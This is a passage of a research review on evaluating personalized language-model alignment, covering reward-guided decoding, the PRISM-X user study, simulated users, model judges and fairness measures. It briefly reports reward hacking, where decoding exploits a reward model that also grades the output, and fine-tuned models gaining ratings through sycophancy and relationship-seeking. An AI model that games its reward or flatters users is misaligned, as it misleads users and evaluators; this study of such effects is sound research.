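ROUGE-1 has a similar weakness as a measure of the final text. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) separates a text's quality, its relevance to the task and its fit to the person. Overlap with a paper's real title mainly rewards relevance, because most of the words in a title come from the paper's subject. Authors also choose one title from many they would have accepted, and they often choose it with co-authors.

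Even among measures of overlap, the choice of measure usually changes which title scores best. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a language model write 64 titles for each abstract. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words in common with the reference title, and BLEU counts shared phrases. The same title scored highest on both for only 31% of abstracts, though that is far more often than chance.

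Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested how well such measures recognize personal style. Given a sample of someone's writing and two other texts of the same kind, ROUGE-1 identified the one by the same author 69.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second test, a language model wrote both texts, one with a sample of the person's writing and one without, and ROUGE-1 picked the personalized one 61.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 80.7% on the first test and 67.8% on the second.

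These texts were mostly hundreds of words long, and a title provides much less evidence. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared two ways to tell whether blog posts have the same author. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a simple comparison of words scored 0.54. A model trained to recognize authors scored 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with five posts together. A fairer test of personal fit would therefore pool several longer texts from each user and use a measure designed to detect authorship.

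### Reward models that judge their own output

Despite these problems, comparing output with the user's own text avoids the worse problem of circular evaluation. Earlier studies of reward-guided decoding often used the same reward model to guide the writing and to judge the result. Decoding searches for text that the reward model scores highly, so a successful search produces a high final score even if the reward model is wrong about what the user wants.

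On Pref-LaMP, the pooled reward model scored its own output above unguided text 99.9% of the time. LoRE did so 73.7% of the time, yet the two had the same ROUGE-1. GenARM scored its own output higher almost as often as the pooled model did, but its titles were slightly further from the real ones than unguided titles were. The most extreme case was the second pooled model with the smallest language model, which scored its own output higher 98.4% of the time even though ROUGE-1 fell from 40.3 to 31.4.

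Rezk and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the system finds text that the reward model scores highly for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't have this problem, because those responses were written without the reward model.

### The case that accuracy does predict results

*Personalized RewardBench* tested six general-purpose reward models in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a small language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) wrote 16 responses and the reward model chose one. In the other, the reward model supplied the scores for training the same language model with PPO. A larger language model then judged how well the responses met the criteria that define what each user wants. The accuracy column is the average over the benchmark's three domains.

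| | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

*Personalized RewardBench* concludes that a reward model's accuracy on its benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how the model will perform in practice. Its main evidence is the benchmark's NDCG score, which was 0.92 for best-of-N sampling and 0.93 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks, built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, scored 0.66–0.70. But NDCG depends mostly on whether the best model is ranked first. With six models, a ranking that puts the best one first and the other five in reverse order still scores 0.90.

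Spearman's correlation, which compares the whole order and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated, was only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Random orderings of six models do at least this well about a third and a quarter of the time, respectively. The least accurate model came second in both tests. *Personalized RewardBench* defends its rankings by noting that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs. This makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still based on only six models and would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 20 reward models for a similar comparison, which lowers that threshold to about 0.45.

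The PPO results are also unstable. The researchers set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero, although Stiennon and colleagues had used this penalty as a safeguard. Two of the six trained models scored lower than the untrained one, which averaged 0.136. Training with Skywork-8B gave 0.36 in one domain and 0.02 in another. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which reward models still work with PPO when this penalty is removed.

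It is also unclear how much the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark reflects the preferences of individual users. Most of the models were given only the question and the two responses, without the user's profile, and the best still reached 76%. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes this to an overlap between what individuals want and what nearly everyone wants, such as clear structure. That is plausible, but the rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general. Human annotators rated them 4.3–4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9–5.0 for the chosen ones, with smaller gaps in accuracy and relevance. A simple classifier that used only words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen response up to 65% of the time. Adding the raw profile to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. They did better when another model first turned the profile into a list of likely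 criteria.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The correlations in the two studies are about the same size. Rezk and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.09–0.36 on TL;DR and 0.25–0.43 on PRISM, and *Personalized RewardBench* reports 0.26 and 0.37. Rezk and colleagues call their figures weak because a developer couldn't choose a method on that basis. *Personalized RewardBench* calls its figures superior because the two earlier benchmarks had correlations of 0.03–0.14. Both descriptions are fair, but the comparison with earlier benchmarks doesn't show whether a developer could use the results to choose a method.

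The studies also use reward models in different ways, some of which depend more on ranking accuracy than others. Best-of-N sampling compares complete responses and needs only their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, where the distances between scores also matter. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments, where some reward models with high accuracy and good best-of-N results did worse in PPO because they came from a different base model or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Decoding token by token is harder still because it needs scores for unfinished text. Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N sampling because they considered it too slow for personalized writing.

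But even for best-of-N sampling, the theorem concerns perfect reward models, and real ones can be far from perfect. Ma, the first author of *Personalized RewardBench*, tested four general reward models in the 2026 study of 64 candidates, this time with the user's profile in the prompt. Ma and colleagues compared each model's choice with the candidate closest to a reference text. On paper titles, the best reward model achieved 2% of the possible gain over taking a single response. On LaMP-QA, the source of the questions in *Personalized RewardBench*, it achieved none. InternLM2-7B, which came first in *Personalized RewardBench*, chose worse titles than a random pick.

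The studies disagree about LaMP-QA partly because they score responses differently: one checks them against the user's criteria, and the other measures overlap with a reference answer. The reference answers came from *Personalized RewardBench*, which had Gemini-3-Flash write its preferred responses, so they are probably not in the user's own words. A response can meet all of the user's criteria and still score badly on overlap because it is worded differently.

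Reward models do better when they are trained for the choice they will make. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict each candidate's overlap with the reference text, and it chose better than all four general models on all nine datasets. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues' *FaST* (2025) learns how much a user cares about each of 20 features, such as humour, then trains a language model on responses it has ranked for that user. They tested both predicting users' choices and writing responses, and report that FaST did best overall. This is some evidence that the two can improve together, although GPT-4o supplied all the preferences.

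But a method can choose better responses without personalizing them. On a task that asks for explanations of why a product or place suits someone, Ma and colleagues replaced each user's fitted parameters or examples with those of a different user. This changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including VPL, PAL and GPO. The methods had learned which explanations were good in general but almost nothing about which ones suited a particular user. Ma and colleagues suggest that the candidate explanations were already personalized, because the language model had the user's profile in its prompt when it wrote them.

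### Putting the user's examples in the prompt

Studies of in-context personalization also seem to contradict each other. Dong and colleagues' retrieval method, which puts three of the user's past choices in Llama-2-7B's prompt, was 48–51% accurate on all three datasets. Rezk and colleagues found that examples in the prompt beat every reward model on Pref-LaMP once the language model had at least 3 billion parameters. With 7 billion, ROUGE-1 was 48.9 with eight retrieved examples, 47.4 with eight random examples from the same user, 46.0 with the best reward-guided system and 45.5 with no information about the user. With 500 million parameters, retrieved examples were slightly worse than none.

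Dong and colleagues blame the limitations of a 7B model, but Rezk and colleagues got their best results at that size. A better explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B is newer than Llama-2-7B and was trained to follow instructions. Llama-2-7B doesn't seem to have used the examples at all. Its accuracy on Personal-LLM was 50% with 1,000 samples to search and 51% with 100,000. Accuracy for individual users ranged from 33% to 62%, which is too wide a range to look like guessing. The model probably favoured the same kind of response for everyone, and some users happened to prefer that kind.

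The tasks also differ, since Dong and colleagues asked the model to judge responses and Rezk and colleagues asked it to write one. Current evidence suggests that examples help more with writing than with judging. In Ma and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B judged candidates using a description of the user that it had inferred from past choices. It achieved only 1–2% of the possible gain, and did no worse without the description. *CUPID* (2025) asked ten language models to infer a user's preferences from earlier conversations. Fewer than half of the preferences each model named were correct, and each model found less than 65% of the real ones. Writing a title in someone's style may be easier because the model can imitate the examples without working out what they have in common.

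Rezk and colleagues found an advantage for prompting on one dataset, measured by overlap with real titles. The eight example titles also show the model the usual style, length and vocabulary of titles in the field, which would raise ROUGE-1 for any author. Examples from a different researcher in the same field would show how much of the 3.4-point gain over unguided writing is personal, but the study doesn't include that comparison. It also can't show whether users would like the results, so people's own ratings of prompted models in PRISM-X are an important complement.

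## Judging by real people, simulated users and model judges

People are the best judges of whether a response suits them. Asking them takes time and money, so most researchers use a substitute: a simulated user (a language model told to play a particular person), a model judge that reads the person's profile, or annotators who know the person only from a profile or past conversations. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues ran the same experiment with real and simulated users, so their results show how well simulated users can replace real ones.

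### What returning users preferred

Two years after the PRISM study, 530 of its 1,500 participants, from 52 countries, came back to try models that had learned from their earlier ratings. They compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on all PRISM participants' preferences.
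- The personalized model learned from the same preferences through Li and colleagues' P-DPO.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions had only demographic details, such as age and employment. Others added GPT-4o's summary of the participant's past preferences.

Each participant made the comparison four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they sent the same opening message to all four models and picked their favourite reply. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

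| | Favourite opening reply (%) | Rating relative to base model | Same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8 | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5 | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Base | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7 | −3.61 | −1.96 |

The pooled model is the most important control because it was trained on the same data as the personalized model. Participants rated the personalized model only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. Without this control, the whole 5.78-point gain would seem to come from personalization, but about three quarters of it came from training that wasn't tailored to the individual.

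Even the 1.46-point gap is uncertain. Its margin of error in the main analysis is about 1.3 points, so the true benefit could be close to zero. In the final rankings, participants placed the personalized model above the pooled one in only 51% of pairs. Technical errors also interrupted about 7% of conversations, most often with the pooled model. The main analysis adjusts for these errors. Dropping the affected conversations instead reduces the gap to 0.9 points, and dropping every participant who saw an error reduces it to 0.4. With no correction, the gap is 4.0 points.

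Participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. Their bids averaged $2.96, and they bid 10 cents more for the personalized model than for the pooled one.

The gap may be small because PRISM has so little data on each participant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that the pooled model may already tailor its answers by topic. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, a model can learn this without knowing who they are. A change in preferences is a less likely explanation, because when participants reread their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences.

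The prompted model came last, mainly because its replies were short. Its opening replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the two fine-tuned models. Adjusting for length removes its disadvantage in first choices and final rankings, and roughly halves it in ratings. The 70-billion-parameter version also scored 6 points lower than the smaller one, and adding the summary of past preferences made no clear difference. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and simple prompts, and they note that in-context personalization probably works better with the strongest models. Their result therefore doesn't show whether putting examples in the prompt, which helped with writing titles in Rezk and colleagues' study, also pleases users.

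### Whether people can tell that a model knows them

Participants also rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. They rated the pooled model 5.5 points higher than the base model, although neither had any information about them, and rated the prompted model, which had their details, 3.9 points lower than the base model. In 79% of opening choices, the reply people liked best was also the one they called most personalized. Users' ratings of personalization therefore seem to measure mostly how much they like a response.

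Participants' behaviour wasn't a reliable guide to their preferences either. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their reported favourite in only 30–39% of cases, whereas ratings and subscription bids agreed on the favourite 72% of the time. The low match rate may partly reflect the study's design, since the researchers told everyone to talk to each model enough to form an opinion.

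Users also care about where a model gets its information. In a survey after the experiment, participants rated how acceptable they found different personalization methods. Methods that learn from users' instructions or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, while those that rely on demographics, chat history, psychological traits or facial expressions averaged 53. The personalized model learned from ratings, one of the two most acceptable methods.

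### What the ratings reward

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. These were specificity (concrete, tailored content), sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences) and opinionatedness (taking clear positions).

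The first column below shows how much the two fine-tuned models differed from the other two. The second column shows how much higher participants rated a conversation for each extra point on a trait, or each extra 100 characters, with the other rows held constant. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each row contributed to the fine-tuned models' lead.

| | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Contribution |
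|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | about 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 6 points, compared with the fine-tuned models' average lead of 6.9 points over the other two. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for about 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between the personalized and pooled models. The personalized model scored highest of the four on both traits, so some of its small lead may come from them.

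These estimates assume that the traits cause the higher ratings, which the experiment can't prove. For instance, people might write more to a model they already like, and so get more text back. The opening replies avoid this problem because people chose between them before the conversations diverged. Among these replies, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57.

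A preference rating can therefore count a side effect as good performance. Suppose someone plans to leave their job and live on savings. One model praises their courage, and another points out that the money will run out in four months. If the user rates the first reply 5 points higher, the evaluation records an improvement, even though the second reply would have served them better. Friendliness isn't always harmful, and some people want it, but a conversation of a few minutes can't show whether it does harm later. Kirk and colleagues did not measure long-term effects. Scoring these traits separately at least shows when a higher rating comes with more flattery.

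Controlling for length also changes the evidence for personalization. Kirk and colleagues note that the personalized model keeps a lead over the base model after the adjustment, and they take this as a sign that individual embeddings capture more than a taste for long answers. However, the pooled model keeps most of its lead too. The gap in ratings between the two shrinks to about 0.7 points, and in the final rankings both have 1.19 times the base model's odds of coming first. Only the opening choices still favour the personalized model, with odds of 1.14 against the pooled model's 1.02. The adjustment may also overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

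### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. It received the person's demographics and their descriptions of their own values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it had its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

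The researchers estimated from each set of rankings how likely each model was to come first. The correlation between the estimates from simulated users and those from real people was 0.99 when the simulator read the real conversations and 0.98 when it had its own conversations. The second version put the four models in the same order as real people did, while the first swapped the personalized and pooled models. In a third version, which started from the participant's real opening message, the correlation was 0.95 and the base and prompted models swapped places. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they cover only four models and the two fine-tuned ones were well ahead of the others.

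The simulated users were much worse at predicting what each individual would say. The table compares them with people's consistency, which is how well each participant's ratings match their ranking.

| | Correct favourite (%) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25 | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3 | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 40.1 | 0.22 |
| Same ranking for everyone | about 31 | about 0.18 |
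| The participant's own ratings | 68.8 | 0.57 |

A tau of 0.11 means that the simulated user ordered 56% of pairs of models as the real person did. A tau of 0.22 corresponds to 61%, and 0.57 to 79%. People gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, so they might have looked less consistent if the researchers had asked again a week later. But this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

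The "same ranking for everyone" row isn't in the study, but it follows from the reported results. It represents a predictor that ignores the person and always gives the order personalized, pooled, base, prompted. Participants' rankings agree with that order on about 59% of pairs, which gives a tau of 0.18. The simulated user that held its own conversations did worse than this, despite having the person's profile. The one that read the real conversations did only slightly better.

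### How an average can be right when most individuals are wrong

Suppose ten people choose between models A and B, and a simulator predicts each person's choice:

| | People 1–4 | People 5–6 | People 7–10 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice | A | A | B | 6 of 10 |
| Simulated choice | B | A | A | 6 of 10 |

The simulator gets the total exactly right, but it is wrong about eight of the ten people. A company could rely on it to choose one model for everybody, but the purpose of personalization is to choose a model for each person, and a company using this simulator to do that would give most people the wrong one.

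Something similar happened in PRISM-X, partly because the simulated users had a strong position bias. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. When they read real conversations instead, the figures were 34% and 15%. Real participants chose the first model 24% of the time and the last 29%. The researchers had randomized the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the totals, but in each individual ranking it could easily outweigh any information the simulator had about the person.

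The conversations also differed. Simulated users tended to bring up general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and recent news. GPT-5.4 rated simulated users as more sycophantic towards the model than real people (3.4 out of 10 against 1.2) and less natural (2.3 against 7.3). Simulated users also repeated details from their profiles, which real people rarely did.

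In response, models were more opinionated, more specific and more sycophantic with simulated users than with real ones. When a real user became more flattering, the fine-tuned models tended to become more flattering in their next reply. With simulated users, they tended to become slightly less flattering. A test with simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up during a real conversation.

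Simulated users don't remove the bias in human ratings either. Length, specificity and sycophancy raised a model's chance of coming first about as much with simulated users as with real people. The only exception was relationship-seeking, which had a smaller effect when the simulated users held their own conversations.

### Model judges and outside annotators

A model judge reads a user's profile and two responses and decides which response suits the user better, without needing to hold a conversation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared such judges with human annotators at three stages of personalization. Its data included 550 real conversations from 50 users. First, a language model listed facts about each user from past conversations. Next, annotators and models decided which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Finally, they compared a generic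 response with one that used the relevant facts.

Model judges marked too many facts as relevant at the second stage, 40–60% compared with about 20% for each human annotator. The models also agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. Average Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. So several model judges may agree because they share the same bias.

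At the third stage, three annotators rated the responses on a five-point scale where 3 meant no preference. They judged 54.6% of the personalized responses to be no better than the generic ones. The annotators' average rating was 3.18, while the five model judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the annotators' average ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, but these reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

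Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight judge, had the highest correlation in the study's results (0.376), although the study's text describes the correlations of open-weight judges as very low. Llama also gave the most inflated ratings. A judge can therefore rank responses comparatively well and still greatly exaggerate how much personalization helps.

The scores are inflated partly because several open-weight judge models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to human annotators' ratings. Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own responses also rewarded these mentions more as judges, although that correlation is based on only five models.

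The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325, so a correlation of 0.3 is better than it sounds. At that level of agreement, a fourth annotator should correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect predictor of the opinions they share at about 0.77. The best judges are therefore not far behind an additional annotator, although both are well below a perfect predictor.

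The annotators were also not the users whose conversations they read. The conversations came from a public dataset that identifies each user only by an anonymized internet address, so nobody could ask the users themselves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Their study measures how closely model judges match three annotators who were strangers to the users.

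*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) compared model judges' answers with people's own choices and found low and inconsistent agreement. Human outsiders did about equally badly. When the models also gave certainty ratings, agreement rose above 80% on the cases they rated as highly certain. A developer could let a model judge those cases and ask users about the rest.

Outsiders often disagree with each other as well. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. They agreed with each other on 47% of the dialogues, and with model judges in 59% of ratings. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that agreement between human judges fell from 94% on ordinary prompts to 40% on personalized ones, though the personalized set was small. For the personalized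 prompts, annotators had to keep track of more requirements and judge from the viewpoint of someone whose preferences they might not share.

Model judges look much better in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026). Nine computer science graduate students compared pairs of responses written for a given profile, and a model judge agreed with their majority vote 90% of the time. The study concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for human preferences. But the students and the model were both judging which response better fitted the same profile, so their agreement shows only that the model interpreted the profile much as the students did. Whether the profile captured what the user wanted remains untested, because the user never saw the responses.

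### The case for better simulators

Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as relatively naive. They recommend that others randomize the order of responses, start conversations from current news, and adjust simulated users to talk more like people. They also name more advanced methods, such as the one in *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which trains a simulator to work out a person's likely stance and emotions before writing that person's reply.

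Survey evidence suggests that simulated respondents are more accurate when they are based on richer information about people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes simulators based on long interviews with real people, who answered the same survey twice, two weeks apart. Researchers divide the simulator's accuracy by the person's consistency between the two surveys. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulator predicts 69% of them correctly, it scores 0.86. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, simulators based on interviews scored 0.83, or 0.86 with survey answers added. Those based only on demographics scored 0.74.

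These scores are much better than GPT-4o's in PRISM-X, but they partly reflect what people have in common. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), giving simulators a detailed record of each person, rather than only demographic details, raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 74.8%. Random answers were 62.9% accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds something similar for personality questionnaires, where a low average error often means only that the model predicts typical answers. Any study claiming that a simulator captures individuals should compare it with one that treats everyone the same.

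Training on real conversations can make simulators much more lifelike. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate simulator for each of five users of role-playing chatbots, with about 1,000 messages per user. A judge who tried to tell each simulator's messages from the real person's mistook the simulator for the person 56% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable to the judge. The judge made that mistake 24% of the time with a language model that was given a written profile of the user.

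But a simulator that writes like someone doesn't necessarily share their preferences. Zhu and colleagues handled preferences separately, by deriving scoring rules from each user's past satisfaction ratings and having GPT-5.5 apply them. When a user had rated two responses in a conversation differently, the personalized rules put them in the right order 61% of the time, compared with 51% for general rules and 50% for chance. The personalized rules' accuracy ranged from 53% to 74% across the five users, and a version of the general rules did better for one of them.

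*UXBench Pro* (2026) found the same split between style and judgement. When simulators could look up a user's past messages, 11 of 12 models wrote more like that user, but only three of ten became better at reproducing the real user's signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its small trained simulators outperform all other released simulators on a broad index, but several models already score above 99% on one test of how well simulators match a real user's persona. Tests like that can no longer distinguish between good simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses a more relevant test, which compares simulators' feedback with real users' feedback in 4,000 conversations.

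The decisive test of a simulator for personalized alignment is whether it can predict which of several new systems a particular person will prefer. Zhu and colleagues used their five simulators to compare 16 chatbots, and no chatbot came first for every user. Qwen3-Max ranked first for one user and thirteenth for another. If these differences are real, they strongly support judging systems separately for each user. The researchers have not yet asked the five people to try all 16 chatbots, so nobody knows whether they would agree with these rankings.

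## Fairness across users

A good average score can hide two kinds of unfairness. A model may predict preferences well for people with common tastes and badly for everyone else, or it may give someone worse answers because of their age, gender, religion or race. The two need separate tests because minority users, meaning those with uncommon preferences, may not belong to a demographic minority. For example, a man from his country's largest ethnic group might want every answer in verse, while a recent immigrant might like what most people like. Researchers test for the first kind by comparing a model's accuracy across users. For the second, they repeat the same question and change only the information the model is given about the user.

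### Accuracy for each of eight users

Dong and colleagues report accuracy for each of the eight users in Personal-LLM, all of which are reward models. User 8 is the only minority user and agrees with the majority on 33% of pairs. The last row is the average of the eight scores.

| User | No further training | Pooled model | GPO | Conditional model | Separate models | Personalized RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
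| 1 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

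The pooled model and GPO have almost the same average accuracy, but they predict poorly for different users. The pooled model is wrong about nearly two thirds of user 8's choices, which is worse than chance. GPO gets 81% of them right, the best result for user 8 in the study, but it does worse than chance for users 2 and 7.

More data would not help the pooled model with user 8. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match this user's choices 33% of the time, and the pooled model is already close to that. Compared with no further training, training on everyone's preferences slightly lowered accuracy for users 7 and 8 and raised it for the other six.

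Personalized RM beats separate models on average and for six of the eight users, but it is 14 points worse for user 8. This is probably because users share most of the model's weights, and user 8 usually disagrees with the others. User 7, by contrast, gains 15 points from what the model learns from other people. Dong and colleagues write that Personalized RM protects minority preferences only partially, although they mark it as fair in their summary of the methods.

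A single minority user is weak evidence about fairness, especially when that user is a reward model. User 8 might disagree with the others because it is defective, in which case matching its preferences would not be an achievement. The table still shows which methods can learn an unusual pattern of choices.

The averages in the table also don't match the study's main results, which are 0.81 for GPO, 0.86 for separate models and 0.88 for Personalized RM with the most training data. The per-user scores are closer to the results with 10,000 training samples, so they may come from that run or a similar one. GPO's two averages differ the most, so its scores are the least certain. The study also lists the same eight scores for VPL as for the pooled model. This may be a copying error, because two separately trained models would almost never match to two decimals for every user, even if VPL had ignored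 its hidden variable.

### Measures of inequality

Several measures can summarize how unevenly a method serves its users. In the formulas below, aᵤ is the accuracy for user u, n is the number of users, and μ is their mean accuracy.

lowest-user accuracy = the smallest aᵤ

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of aᵤ / μ

Gini coefficient = Σᵤ Σᵥ |aᵤ − aᵥ| / (2n²μ)

slope = β₁ in the line of best fit aᵤ = β₀ + β₁ × (support rate of u)

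The Gini coefficient is the average gap in accuracy between two randomly drawn users, divided by twice the mean accuracy. If half of all users have an accuracy of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the coefficient of variation is 0.29 and the Gini coefficient is 0.14. Both are zero when all users have the same accuracy.

The slope measures whether people with common preferences get better predictions. It comes from a line that predicts each user's accuracy from their support rate. For Personal-LLM, *PAFO* defines the support rate as the average share of other users who would choose the same response, taken across the user's preference pairs. With a slope of 0.5, the line predicts accuracy 20 percentage points higher for a user with a 90% support rate than for one with a 50% support rate.

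The next table applies these measures to the eight users. Dong and colleagues don't report support rates, so the slopes use the pooled model's accuracy for each user as a rough substitute. This makes the pooled model's slope 1, and the other slopes show how much of its bias towards common preferences remains.

| | Mean | Lowest user | Coefficient of variation | Gini | Slope (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
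| Pooled model | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 1 |
| GPO | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Personalized RM | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Separate models | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Separate models look fairest on every measure except the slope, where GPO looks fairest. GPO's slope is close to zero because it serves user 8 well and fails user 2, whose preferences are common. A slope near zero therefore means only that a method's failures have little to do with how common a person's preferences are, and the method may still treat some people badly.

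The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient also tend to understate inequality in accuracy, because they measure accuracy from zero, although guessing scores 0.5. Under Personalized RM, accuracy is 0.95 for user 6 and 0.57 for user 8, or 45 and 7 points better than chance. User 6's margin over chance is more than six times user 8's, but the raw score is less than twice as high.

### Equality that helps nobody

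A reward model that chose at random between the responses in every pair would have an accuracy of 0.5 for every user. Its coefficient of variation, Gini coefficient and slope would all be zero, so it would be perfectly fair by these measures.

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, compares a population in which everyone is at 150 on a scale of well-being with one in which half are at 199 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would have to prefer the first, although everyone in it is worse off. The objection also applies to people who count inequality as just one bad thing among others. As Parfit presents it, they must accept that bringing everyone down to the same low level makes the world better in one respect, which most people find hard to believe.

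An egalitarian can accept that conclusion and still reject the coin-flipping model, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in equality. Unequal service can also do harm. If two people compete for the same job and only one has an assistant that suits them, the other may be worse off than if neither had one. This is a reason to measure gaps in addition to accuracy.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that in practice many methods for making algorithms fairer work partly by reducing performance for the groups that had been doing well. The usual measures record only the difference between groups, so lowering the higher score improves the result as much as raising the lower one. They object most to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group.

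Replacing Personalized RM with separate models would cause losses of this kind. User 8 would gain 14 points and user 5 would gain 3, but the other six users would each lose between 3 and 15. A developer could avoid these losses by using separate models only for users 5 and 8 and keeping Personalized RM for everyone else. This would give each user the better of the two methods and raise the average to 0.86. The real improvement would be a little smaller, since the developer would have to choose each user's method without looking at the test results.

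### Helping the worst-off

One response to the levelling-down objection is the max-min rule, which ranks methods by the score of their worst-off user. Under this rule, lowering other users' scores doesn't improve a method's rank if the lowest score stays the same. Separate models rank first among the methods in the table because their lowest score, 0.71, is higher than any other method's lowest score.

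However, the max-min rule ignores everyone except the worst-off. It would rank a model with an accuracy of 0.58 for all eight users above Personalized RM, whose accuracy is 0.57 for user 8 and at least 0.83 for everyone else. A less extreme alternative is Parfit's priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses an adjustable formula of this kind to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget, and proves that the formula gives the max-min result at a sufficiently extreme setting.

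Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum that the system must reach for every group. If the minimum accuracy were 0.70 for every user, only separate models would pass. Once everyone reaches the minimum, the developer is free to improve the average. The minimum is difficult to choose and depends on how much a wrong prediction harms the user.

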